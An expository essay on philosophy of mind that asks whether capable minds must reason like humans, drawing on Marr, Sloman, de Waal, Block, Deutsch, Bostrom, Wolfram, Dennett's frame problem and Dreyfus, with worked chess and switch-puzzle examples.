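# Must intelligent minds reason like humans? Arguments about possible minds

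## What it means for minds to reason alike

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about how far minds could differ, and much of the disagreement depends on what it means to reason "alike". Some think that any mind that becomes good enough at solving problems will end up thinking much as people do, because logic, mathematics and the physical world are the same for everybody. Others think that human thinking is one design among a great many, and that an intelligent alien or machine could differ from us in almost every way. The disagreement matters in theology, where people argue about what God would do, and in artificial intelligence (AI), where they argue about what goals a machine far more capable than any human would pursue.

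Three players could choose the same chess move by different methods. In their position, White can force checkmate in two moves by first putting the queen right beside the black king, where a rook has to capture it. The rook then stands on the king's last escape square, and a white knight gives mate. A human player sees this almost at once because she has met the pattern before and knows its name (a smothered mate), and she spends a few seconds checking that it works. A simple chess program has no stored patterns. It tries every legal move, every reply and every second move, which comes to 27,000 sequences at thirty legal moves a turn, and it picks the move that leads to mate whatever the reply. The third player is an alien whose senses do not pick out separate pieces. It perceives each square as more or less reachable and works backwards from the arrangements in which a king has nowhere to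 go.

The human, the program and the alien share standards, meaning what counts for them as correct reasoning. Each chooses the move because no reply escapes mate, and each would reject it if a single reply did. The human and the alien differ greatly in their concepts, meaning what they divide the world into. Her board contains pieces and pins, while his contains only squares and degrees of reach. All three use different methods, meaning the ways they compute. Their aims, the things they pursue, may differ too. The human wants to win. The program selects the move with the best score, and people dispute whether that amounts to wanting anything. Suppose the alien finds an unfinished game unpleasant and wants it over as soon as possible, whoever wins. Nothing in this position would reveal that aim, but he would walk into mate in a position where that was the quickest way to end the game.

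Two minds can be alike in one of these four respects and differ in others, and an argument that establishes likeness in one often has no bearing on the rest. From a proof that every thinker must reject contradictions, we would learn something about the alien's standards but nothing about his dislike of long games. Similarly, two people may share every concept and method in chess and still want different results, if one of them has taken a bribe to lose.

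Claims that minds reason alike also differ in scope. The broadest cover every possible mind, including minds that will never exist. Narrower ones cover every capable mind, meaning every mind that can solve a wide range of new and hard problems. Others cover only most of the minds likely to arise through evolution, engineering or some other process. One coherent description of an exception refutes a claim about every possible mind. An exception to a claim about capable minds must also be capable, so a creature that formed its beliefs by rolling dice would not count. Imagined exceptions cannot refute a claim about most likely minds, because that claim depends on which processes produce minds and what kinds of minds they tend to produce.

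Claims of difference need the same care. Showing that a radically alien mind is possible refutes only the broadest claim of likeness and leaves open whether such minds are at all probable. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reproduces the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of humanity as a tiny circle on a huge map of possible minds. The picture is primarily about which minds are possible, rather than how probable they are.

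### Marr's three levels

A standard way to distinguish what the three chess players work out from how they do it comes from the study of vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that nobody completely understands an information-processing device until they can describe it at three levels. He illustrated the idea with a supermarket cash register.

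The top level describes what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr called it a theorem that these conditions define addition. That is slightly too strong, since a register that rolled over to zero at 100 dollars would satisfy all four. Still, what the register has to compute depends on the task, whatever machinery is inside.

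The middle level is the procedure, together with the notation it uses. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. A power of ten is obvious in Arabic numerals and a power of two is obvious in binary, while multiplication is very hard in Roman numerals. The usual procedure for adding Arabic numerals is to start at the right and carry. The bottom level is the material that carries out the procedure. A child adding on paper may be following the same procedure as a cash register, though the child uses nerve cells and the register uses wires and transistors. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a computer out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that runs the standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe.

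Two minds can be alike at one level and differ at the next, because the same task can be done by several procedures and the same procedure can run in very different materials. Marr called the three levels "coupled, but only loosely", and the material does influence the procedure. Nerve cells grow connections easily and in three dimensions, roughly ten thousand per cell, while a conventional computer's wiring is more or less flat and has about as many connections as gates. Procedures that do many things at once therefore suit a brain better than such a computer. A mind's material gives some reason to expect certain procedures, but only as a tendency.

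To tell whether two minds that give the same answers also share a method, Marr advised looking at how they fail, because different procedures tend to break down in quite different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio had proposed two procedures for the same task, either of which the brain might use to match the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception counted against the first as an account of the brain and, in his judgement, roughly supported the second. The same test would distinguish the chess players, because the human slows down when the position is unfamiliar and the program slows down when the mate lies many moves deep.

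Concepts and methods belong to Marr's middle level, and standards belong to the top level, along with the account of what makes an answer right. Aims don't fit the scheme well. Marr's "why" is the reason addition suits a shop, which is a fact about shopkeepers and customers, and the cash register itself has no aim in adding.

*Marr's three levels*, a re-evaluation in the journal *Minds and Machines*, objects that the word "level" confuses two things: how finely one describes a device, and what job a part does within a larger whole. Carrying a digit, for example, is a step in a procedure for adding, but it is also a small task in its own right, which a machine could perform in several ways. A human chess player and a chess program share a method if described coarsely, since both consider a move, run through replies and reject what fails, but not if described finely. Anyone who claims that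 two minds share a method should therefore say how fine the description is. The number of levels has also varied, as Marr (1976) had counted four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*.

### Sloman's space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". The phrase "the space of possible minds" has become the usual name for all the minds that could exist, whether evolved, built or never realised. Sloman wanted researchers to abandon the idea that "there is one major boundary between things with and without minds" (quoted in Ball, *The Book of Minds*, 2022). Adults differ from infants, people from chimpanzees and mice, and all of them from machines. Even two identical computers differ when they run different programs.

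Sloman proposed two tasks to replace the search for a boundary between things with minds and things without. The first was descriptive: to survey what different minds can and cannot do, including inward abilities such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem. Yampolskiy summarises the second, which Sloman called exploratory, as the study of how different virtual machines might explain the survey's results. A virtual machine is specified by what its software does, regardless of its circuits. For the chess program, the proposal replaces the question "does it have a mind?" with smaller ones, such as whether it can learn from a lost game, explain a move or notice that it is stuck, and which designs give a system one of these abilities without the others.

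Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, points out that several aspects of consciousness tend to occur together in humans, and suggests that an AI could have some without the others. For example, it could be aware of its surroundings but have no emotion and no capacity to suffer. If two abilities occur together because no design could have one without the other, we can infer that an alien with the first also has the second. We cannot infer this if they occur together in humans only because of our species' history. Studying humans cannot show which explanation is right, because all humans have both abilities.

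Sloman thought the space of possible minds contained many discontinuities and extremes. He was equally firm in denying that it was a smooth spectrum and that it had two halves. Later writers have kept the idea of a space, but not always its discontinuities. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats intelligence as a continuum with many dimensions, in which a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model occupy different regions. *Cognition spaces* (2026) compares such continuum views with views that cognition requires particular architectures, and finds that both rest on substantial theoretical assumptions. If the space is smooth, a mind built slightly differently from ours should behave slightly differently, and what we know about people should also apply to similar minds. We can't rely on that inference if the space has discontinuities. Ball says that the cartography of this space "has still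 scarcely begun", and nobody has mapped it in enough detail to say where the discontinuities are.

### Anthropomorphism and its opposite

Comparisons between humans and other minds go wrong in two directions. One is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something without independent grounds. The ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes mocked Homer's humanlike gods by remarking that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. *Are we in anthropodenial?* (de Waal, 1997) gives the example of a visitor who sees a rhesus monkey grin and may suppose that it is delighted, when rhesus monkeys in fact bare their teeth in submission.

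De Waal, who studied chimpanzees, coined the term "anthropodenial" for the opposite of anthropomorphism, which is the failure to see what is humanlike in other animals or animal-like in people. The term can be extended beyond animals to the denial of a shared trait merely because a mind is not human. His best-known example is Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo in Chicago who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure and carried him to a door. When some scientists suggested that she had acted from a confused maternal instinct, de Waal replied that nobody looks for that sort of explanation when a person rescues a dog.

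Defining anthropomorphism as the attribution of human traits without good evidence avoids having to decide which traits are uniquely human. Researchers on animal minds commonly define it as the attribution of *uniquely* human traits, but Andrews observes in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that those who worry about the error then have to say which traits those are, and that is often what is in dispute. Under the evidence-based definition, if there is good evidence that a gorilla feels sympathy, saying so is not a mistake, however human the trait may sound.

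De Waal's grounds were partly evolutionary. When two closely related species act in the same way, he argued, the simplest explanation is that the same mental processes lie behind the action. This argument is reasonable for gorillas but weak for the alien, who shares no ancestor with anyone on Earth. It fails for the chess program, whose behaviour matches the human player's exactly but comes from a different process. De Waal's other recommendation, to use the resemblance to humans as a source of hypotheses, applies more widely. Once observers suspect that chimpanzees give false alarms to deceive one another, they can work out what would demonstrate deception and look for it.

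Language models are AI systems that learn from large quantities of text to produce more of it. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish two ways of wrongly denying that these models have an ability. One is to treat every failure on a test as proof that the ability is missing. In the mirror test, for example, experimenters put a visible mark on an animal's body and see whether it uses its reflection to find the mark, but an animal may fail because it has no interest in removing it. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful method because humans do not use it. They argue that a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if people learn a different procedure, whereas a model that relies on a table of memorised sums cannot, because it fails on new ones. Their proposed test is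 therefore generality, which a program can sometimes meet better than a person, as in the smothered mate, where the human relied on a remembered pattern and the program worked out the answer from the rules.

### Definitions of mind and reasoning

Most arguments about whether minds reason alike can start from minimal definitions. A mind is a system that takes in information, keeps some of it, and uses it to reach conclusions or choose actions. Reasoning is the use of information already held to reach a new conclusion or decision. A chess program meets both definitions if it stores the lines it has examined. Many people will object that something without consciousness, or without a body and needs of its own, merely processes data and is not a mind. They may be right, and no definition of a mind is generally accepted.

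It is better to start with a minimal definition of a mind, because a richer one can settle the question before anyone has argued about it. Yampolskiy defines a mind as an instantiated intelligence with a knowledge base about its environment and, assuming materialism is true, treats every mind as a program, so a string of binary digits can represent any mind. This rules out from the start the possibility that a mind might do things no program can do.

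In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman shows that the same problem arises with self-consciousness. If a system is self-conscious whenever it uses information about its own states, then every living organism is self-conscious, and so is any program that checks whether two of its stored values are equal. If self-consciousness also requires lasting, high-level descriptions of what the system is doing, which it can store and compare over time, most of these programs and organisms no longer qualify. Both results follow from the choice of definition, not from a discovery about programs. As he did in 1984, Sloman recommends asking about particular capabilities and the designs that produce them.

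A definition of reasoning can assume likeness from the start. If reasoning means drawing only those conclusions that follow logically, then all reasoners share our logic, and an alien who breaks its laws is no counterexample because he doesn't count as reasoning. The thin definition leaves his case open, but it also includes some very bad reasoners and some very simple machines. A rival conception, mind as memory plus logic, looks almost the same as the thin definition. It treats a mind as a store of information and a set of rules for deriving conclusions from it. Because it specifies rules of logic where the thin definition has only the word "uses", anyone who accepts it has already granted part of the case for likeness in standards.

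## Mind as memory plus logic

If a mind is memory plus logic, thinking means applying a finite set of rules to stored information. Someone who remembers that the chemist shuts at six, and sees that it is half past six, needs one rule to conclude that the chemist has shut. On this view, minds can differ only in their information, rules, size and speed. Critics say that it leaves out bodies, feelings and needs. It also has no place for a God who neither remembers nor infers.

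The view that a mind is memory plus logic guarantees shared standards only if the rules have to be valid. Between the seventeenth and twentieth centuries, the people who developed the view relaxed this condition until they allowed any mechanical rule, including invalid ones.

### From reckoning to the standard model

Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of this view in *Leviathan* (1651). He described memory as fading sensation and reason as "reckoning", the adding and subtracting of names. Two names added make a statement, two statements make a syllogism (an argument with two premises), and a string of syllogisms makes a proof. In *De Corpore* (1655) he imagined someone who sees a distant shape and thinks "body", sees it move by itself and adds "animate", then hears it speak and adds "rational", reaching the sum "man". Individuals make mistakes in reasoning as they do in arithmetic, but Hobbes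 thought that reason itself was always right, so his version implies shared standards.

Hobbes did not explain what sort of mechanism could do the adding. Alan Turing found one in 1936 by considering what a clerk does when calculating on paper. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each state of the machine and each symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A few rules are enough to add one to a binary number, for example. The machine starts at the right and moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until it meets a 0 or a blank, which it changes to 1 before stopping. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). The tape is the memory and the table is the logic, but Turing's definition does not require the table to be sensible, so one that got every sum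 wrong would still define a Turing machine.

Turing also proved that one machine, given enough time and memory, can compute whatever any other Turing machine can, a property called universality. The universal machine's tape holds a coded copy of another machine's table, followed by that machine's input, and its own table specifies how to look up the coded rules and carry them out. Universality also blurs the line between memory and logic, since the rules of arithmetic or chess can be stored on the tape as data. Philosophers later based the simplest version of functionalism on such machines. Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, and in this version, as the philosopher Ned Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*, a mental state is a state of a Turing machine.

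In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, turned the idea into a claim about all general intelligence. They defined a physical symbol system as a set of physical patterns that combine into larger structures, together with processes that create, copy, alter and destroy those structures. The structures can refer to things outside the system, and some are instructions the system can carry out. Their physical symbol system hypothesis was that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, roughly behaviour as flexible as a human's. By this they meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system, and that any large enough symbol system can be organised to be intelligent. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis, comparable to the germ theory of disease.

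The "necessary" half applies to every capable mind, but it establishes only a limited similarity, since two symbol systems could have different concepts, procedures and goals. Artificial neural networks cast doubt on even this similarity, because they store what they learn in the strengths of many connections, and nobody has to put symbols into them. Researchers still dispute whether capable networks come to contain symbols in Newell and Simon's sense.

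John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a more detailed design in *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), drawing on three computer models of human thinking called ACT-R, Soar and Sigma. Its five parts are perception, working memory, declarative long-term memory (facts), procedural long-term memory (rules for acting) and a motor system. If somebody asks you for seven times eight, perception puts the question into working memory. A rule in procedural memory matches it and requests the answer from declarative memory, which returns 56, and another rule tells the motor system to say it. Choosing each rule takes about 50 milliseconds in humans. The rules need not be valid inferences, and the system can learn them by trial and reward. *A Standard Model of the Mind* makes claims only about "human-like" minds, so it does not establish what an alien mind would need.

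### Block's lookup table

A machine with a vast memory and almost no logic could in principle hold a conversation. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a hypothetical one. Its programmers list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions all make sense. To keep that side consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the tester's reply, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

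Block estimated the size of the list. The psychologist George Miller had put the number of grammatical twenty-word sentences at around 10^30, and Block assumed, "utterly arbitrarily" in his words, that 10^15 of them are meaningful. An hour's conversation contains perhaps a hundred sentences, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations. By the same estimate, there are 10^150 possible ten-sentence conversations, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

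He also described a smaller machine, for which the programmers write only one reply to each remark, so the number of possible conversations grows only with the tester's choices. They would need 10^75 replies to cover the fifth remark and 10^90 to cover the sixth, which is ten billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. An hour's talk, with fifty remarks from the tester, would require 10^750.

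Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If so, the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He called this last claim psychologism. He did not think the size of the list mattered, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so that all the brilliance in his play comes from the grandmasters.

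Psychologism does not imply that intelligent minds must work as ours do. Block imagined Martians who behave just like humans but whose psychology reflects different engineering choices, such as translating every sentence into a logical notation before reasoning from it. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent. His argument rules out only very simple processing over an enormous memory. A machine that works this way lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which might have to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving. Block admitted that he could not say much more about it.

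*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. One obvious weakness is that a list compiled last year contains nothing about this week's news. Block had anticipated this objection and answered that an intelligent castaway would be equally ignorant. His answer works for the news, but a defender of the behavioural view could look for other differences.

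The size of the table matters more for real minds than it did for Block's purpose. Nobody can build a table of 10^750 replies, so anything that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the tester likes must generate its replies from a far smaller store, which takes more than lookup. Good conversation therefore remains evidence of inference in practice. Newell and Simon had made a similar point about search. Each further step in a problem can multiply the possibilities to be examined, and they held that the role of intelligence is to prevent this growth.

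Block considered adding this requirement to the definition of intelligence but found it either too weak or too strong. If a mind only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a smaller table with added conversational tricks might qualify. Humans might fail a requirement to avoid the explosion altogether, because our own methods may only postpone it.

Block's machine has a memory and a rule, so it satisfies the memory-plus-logic view as usually stated. Anyone who agrees with Block that the machine has only the intelligence of a toaster must therefore say which rules are rich enough to count. We can't settle this from Turing's definition or from the word "logic".

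### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, used universality to argue for a much stronger likeness. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's, a remark that Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* quotes. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) Deutsch rejected the suggestion. His argument, as he gives it there and in later interviews, has four premises:

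1. A universal computer, given enough time and memory, can simulate every physical process, including whatever happens in an alien's brain or an AI.
2. The human brain is a universal computer. As hardware, it can therefore differ from other minds only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with the same technology that anyone else uses.
3. People are universal explainers, which means that they can understand anything that anyone can explain.
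4. No mind can do more than explain everything that has an explanation.

It follows that no mind can surpass ours in kind, only in speed and memory.

The first premise is a claim about physics. Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, calls it the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle and says most educated people already believe it, even if they don't realise it, since nobody is surprised that a computer can simulate an aircraft or a bomb. Deutsch told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that aliens could have faster computers with more memory "but that's it", unless our best physics is wrong. Doyle (1982), in *The Foundations of Psychology*, argued that machines in some possible universes might compute what no Turing machine can, and that a science of all possible minds should include the minds in those universes. Deutsch's conclusion therefore covers minds in a universe with physics like ours,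 which is an extremely broad class but doesn't include every possible mind.

One objection to the second premise is that a mind might need special hardware for things like love or mathematical insight. Deutsch answers in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that any such part of the brain affects the rest only through electrical and chemical signals. A device that computed the same signals could replace it, and someone born without the part could have the device fitted.

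Patel also asked whether the large minority of American adults who cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that with the right education they could, and that a difficulty so common must lie in their software, meaning what they have learned and wanted to learn. Patel replied that the IQs of identical twins adopted by different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some trait nobody has measured might lead families to treat the twins alike, which is possible but a guess. His conclusion about aliens doesn't depend on this guess, because it requires only that some people be universal explainers.

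The argument depends most on its third premise, which universality in Turing's sense does not establish, because an explainer has to think of the explanation, while a universal computer only has to run the program it is given. Deutsch himself told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human mind, because apes have enough memory even without our specialised brain parts. If he is right, apes cannot understand quantum theory mainly because of their program. We would then need a reason to believe that no program could surpass ours as ours surpasses the ape's.

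Deutsch's reason is that the alternative amounts to believing in the supernatural. If something remained beyond us however much speed and memory we added, he argues, the world would not be fully explicable, and we might as well return to myths. But something can have a lawful explanation that humans are bad at grasping. A commenter in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* adds that if there were something humans could not think of, no human could offer it as a counterexample. The lack of known counterexamples is therefore weak evidence for the premise.

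### What universality leaves open

A machine's universality determines what it can eventually compute but not which method it uses, and the method can matter far more than the hardware. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses the two, and compares his view to saying that all universal computers are equally capable.

Suppose there are a hundred switches, each either on or off. For each of a hundred groups of these switches, we know whether the number that are on is odd or even, and exactly one arrangement of the switches fits all these clues. One way to find it is to try every arrangement. There are 2^100 of them, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so a computer that tried a billion a second could take 40 trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

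The other method is elimination, which combines clues to remove switches from them. Suppose there are three switches, A, B and C, and the clues are that A and B together are odd, B and C together are odd, and all three together are even. The first and third clues differ only by C, and one is odd while the other is even, so C must be on. Then B is off by the second clue, and A is on by the first. For a hundred switches, we choose a clue that includes the first switch and combine it with every other clue that includes that switch, which removes the switch from those other clues. We repeat this for each switch. That takes a hundred rounds, each changing up to 99 clues of about a hundred entries, or roughly a million steps in total. A person with pencil and paper doing one step a second without rest would finish in under twelve days.

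Both methods run on universal machines and reach the same answer, but the human using the good method finishes long before the faster computer using the bad one.

Deutsch would probably reply that we could learn the method. He would be right, since people invented elimination and students learn it in an afternoon. He could add that some problems may have no short method. He conceded to Patel that we could not solve some travelling-salesman problems (finding the shortest route through many cities) within the age of the universe, and if no shortcut exists, a superior alien cannot have one either.

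But being able to carry out a method does not guarantee that we would find it or understand why it works. A computer trying all 2^100 arrangements does not switch to elimination by itself. We also cannot find methods by testing every possible program, because there are 2^100 programs of a hundred bits. A mind that routinely discovered in a day what would take us a million years would be ahead of us before it taught us anything. If Deutsch called this a difference in speed, he would also have to call elimination just a faster way of trying every arrangement, and the distinction between speed and kind, on which his conclusion depends, would lose most of its meaning.

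Block observed that a person who knew only English could memorise suitable replies in Chinese and appear to converse intelligently. Following somebody else's method may likewise leave us without understanding. Deutsch replies that people have always understood the world with the help of tools, and he quotes Einstein's supposed remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. One critic in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* answers that the important results went back into Einstein's head, where he could reason further with them. The critic adds that in kindergarten he could have carried out each operation of Boolean algebra, but without knowing why, and that he could not have worked it out again if he had forgotten it.

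The same critic grants that gradual additions to his brain might let his future self understand anything, though that self could not necessarily explain it to him as he is now. This seems a fair estimate of what Deutsch's argument can show. If the argument works, it shows what people could become with unlimited additions, but not how present people compare with a mind that already has them, or what such a mind would want. Deutsch told Patel that an AI with human-level generality could in principle fall in love and be good or evil, but this describes what the AI could be like and leaves its actual aims open.

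### Faster minds and bigger brains

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms in *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom suggests that it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon if it ran at ten thousand times human speed. Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing mind or group. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a qualitative sense.

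The switches roughly illustrate the difference. The trial-and-error computer would still need up to 40 million years if it were a million times faster or shared the work among a million copies of itself. A mind that thinks of elimination can solve the problem without the extra speed or copies.

Deutsch can accept the speed and collective forms of superintelligence but not the quality form, unless it reduces to them. Bostrom argues for the quality form by pointing to animals, and to people who lack a particular ability, such as recognising tunes, but have normal general intelligence. He infers that some human talents depend on specialised circuits as well as general processing power, and that other possible circuits might support talents nobody has. The inference is plausible, but it leaves open how valuable those talents would be. Deutsch answers, as he did about love, that we could compute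 whatever the missing circuit computes.

Bostrom's distinction between a mind's direct and indirect reach explains much of the disagreement. Direct reach is what a mind can do itself, while indirect reach includes whatever it could do by first building better minds or tools. Bostrom argues that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the others, and that present-day humans share it if we can eventually create any of them. This is close to Deutsch's conclusion. But minds with the same indirect reach can still differ enormously in direct reach, which is what counts when they have limited time to solve a problem.

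Stephen Wolfram agrees with Deutsch that there is no higher kind of computation to discover. *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) starts from his principle of computational equivalence, which holds that systems above a low threshold of complexity are generally capable of computation as sophisticated as any. Many such systems are also computationally irreducible, which means that the only general way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Brains lack the resources to do this for the world around them, so they look for regularities that let them skip steps, which Wolfram calls "pockets of computational reducibility". The concept of a rock, for example, lets us ignore most of the detail in what we see and still predict what will happen if we drop the rock.

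On Wolfram's account, a bigger brain could use more of these regularities at once. Human languages have around 30,000 common words, and adults can keep perhaps five to seven items in working memory. With more of both, a mind could have single words for things that take us whole phrases, and could follow more deeply nested sentences. It could also notice analogies between fields that no one person has time to learn, which Wolfram thinks might put it "in a fundamental way" beyond us. He gives an example from engineering: people learned to fly helicopters but could not control quadcopters until digital controllers took over most of the work. Deutsch could count this as a success for people with tools, but it also shows a limit of the unaided brain, which had too many things to adjust at once.

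Wolfram imagines that we might follow a conversation between such minds the way a dog follows one about philosophy, catching only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". But he expects they could give us a simplified version. In his experience, abstract ideas that seem impenetrable at first can mostly be understood with familiar patterns of reasoning once one gets used to them, and education has sometimes achieved what seemed to require a bigger brain.

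This favours Deutsch, but the sample is biased, since the abstractions Wolfram has come to understand are necessarily ones a human brain can manage. Wolfram's positive predictions are also speculative. They rest largely on the observation that artificial neural networks have gained new abilities as they have grown, and he admits that he does not know how many concepts would be useful. If he is right, more memory can change which concepts and methods a mind can use, and "only more memory" is a much smaller concession than it sounds.

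## Richer conceptions of mind

Critics of the memory-plus-logic view disagree about what it leaves out. Some say a mind must also select the memories that matter at the moment, while others say it needs emotions, the right organisation or conscious experience. Defenders usually reply that whatever is missing is only more memory and rules.

A richer conception of mind can imply that minds are either more or less alike. For example, if every capable mind needs emotion, then capable aliens have it too, but if something else can serve the same function, they may lack it.

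### The frame problem

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too, and the robot has this fact in memory but never works out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot labels each of its plan's implications as relevant or irrelevant, and is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones when its bomb goes off.

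Dennett calls the robots' difficulty the frame problem. More knowledge would not help. He supposes that the second robot knows the probability of every effect of its action, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon and a 0.999996 chance that the room will contain no live elephants. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others in time.

The name "frame problem" comes from a narrower problem that the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a program has one rule that painting a thing changes its colour and another that moving a thing changes its position. Somebody paints a red box blue and moves it into the garden. The program can deduce that the box is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because it has no rule that moving a thing leaves its colour unchanged. Programmers can add that rule, which is called a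 "frame axiom". But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs almost 100,000 such axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem*.

Better rules largely solved this narrower problem. In classical logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers developed "non-monotonic" logics in which it can, and could then replace the thousands of axioms with one general rule, that an action is assumed to leave a thing unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, considered the narrow problem essentially solved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees, though it adds that the details took years of work. Dennett had described assuming that other things are equal as a distinctively human way of reasoning. McCarthy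 answered that it is no more distinctively human than logic. He seems right, since any mind with incomplete information has reason to make such assumptions.

The wider problem is how a mind finds what is relevant. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is clear. A programmer could write rules about what matters in each context, but the robot then needs a way to recognise the context, and which features it should look at depends on a wider context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, argues that this leads to an endless regress of rules for applying rules. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI whom Dennett quotes, made the related point that adding relevance rules to a logical system doesn't stop it from producing unwanted conclusions, and also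 makes it produce "annoying statements about their irrelevancy".

A defender of rules can point out that people overlook things too, so a robot might check only a few likely side effects. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this doesn't explain how the robot decides which ones to check. But this regress of rules about what to check has to stop somewhere in humans as well, and McCarthy suggests how it could. A reasoner asked why he follows a basic rule of logic can give a justification, but the cause is "the way I'm built". Likewise, a mind may attend to sudden noises because of how it is built, without consulting a rule about when noises matter.

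Present-day language models have something like this sense of relevance. Their "attention" mechanism calculates how strongly each piece of a text should influence the processing of the others, using numbers adjusted during training. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that this finds relevant features without a regress of rules, but objects that the model calculates relevance instead of caring about it. That may be a real difference from humans, but it doesn't show that the calculation fails. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that very large models sometimes didn't update the state of the objects that an action affected. But people also forget the spoon in the cup, so occasional failures don't show that a system has no sense of relevance.

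Systems with more memory and more rules therefore handle relevance better than the critics expected, if "memory" includes millions of learned numbers that nobody could read as a list of facts. But their success does not by itself explain how minds find what is relevant, and *What active inference still can't do* (2025) maintains that no framework in cognitive science has yet explained it.

Any capable mind with limited time must ignore most of what it knows. Dennett says that a creature that needed a million years to solve each problem would not be intelligent. But minds could differ in how they ignore things. Dennett observes that wheels are superb technology, yet no large animal has them. He uses "cognitive wheel" for a design that does a mental job well but resembles nothing in the brain. An alien could share our need to ignore things but use a cognitive wheel to do it.

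### Skill without rules

Dreyfus also denied that everyday skill consists of following rules. He drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who started from what it is like to be absorbed in a task. On this account, a woman who knows her city finds her way without looking up facts about its streets, because experience has changed how they look to her. At a familiar corner, she simply feels drawn to turn. If the turn is a mistake, she learns to see finer differences between corners. What stands out to her depends on her needs, interests and bodily capacities. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, summarises Dreyfus as claiming that the frame problem results partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

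The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to do without such representations. His robots kept checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal model that could go out of date. Dreyfus called this an important advance but thought it avoided the frame problem without solving it. The robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, rather like ants, so nothing became newly relevant to them.

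A skilled person might follow rules without noticing. Introspection can't rule this out because, as Dennett says, we are conscious of only the upper surface of what our brains do. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) gives a better argument than introspection against the idea that skill consists of following rules. It uses the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in an old Chinese story, who continuously adjusts his wrist and the force of his blade as he cuts. A list of if-then rules would have to cover every combination of angle, force and resistance. The paper says robots became dexterous when engineers stopped writing such lists and let them learn by imitation and by trial and error.

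Still, a trained robot's computer follows rules for adding and multiplying numbers, even though nobody can write down the robot's skill as rules about knives and joints. Both sides can be right, because they are describing the robot at different levels.

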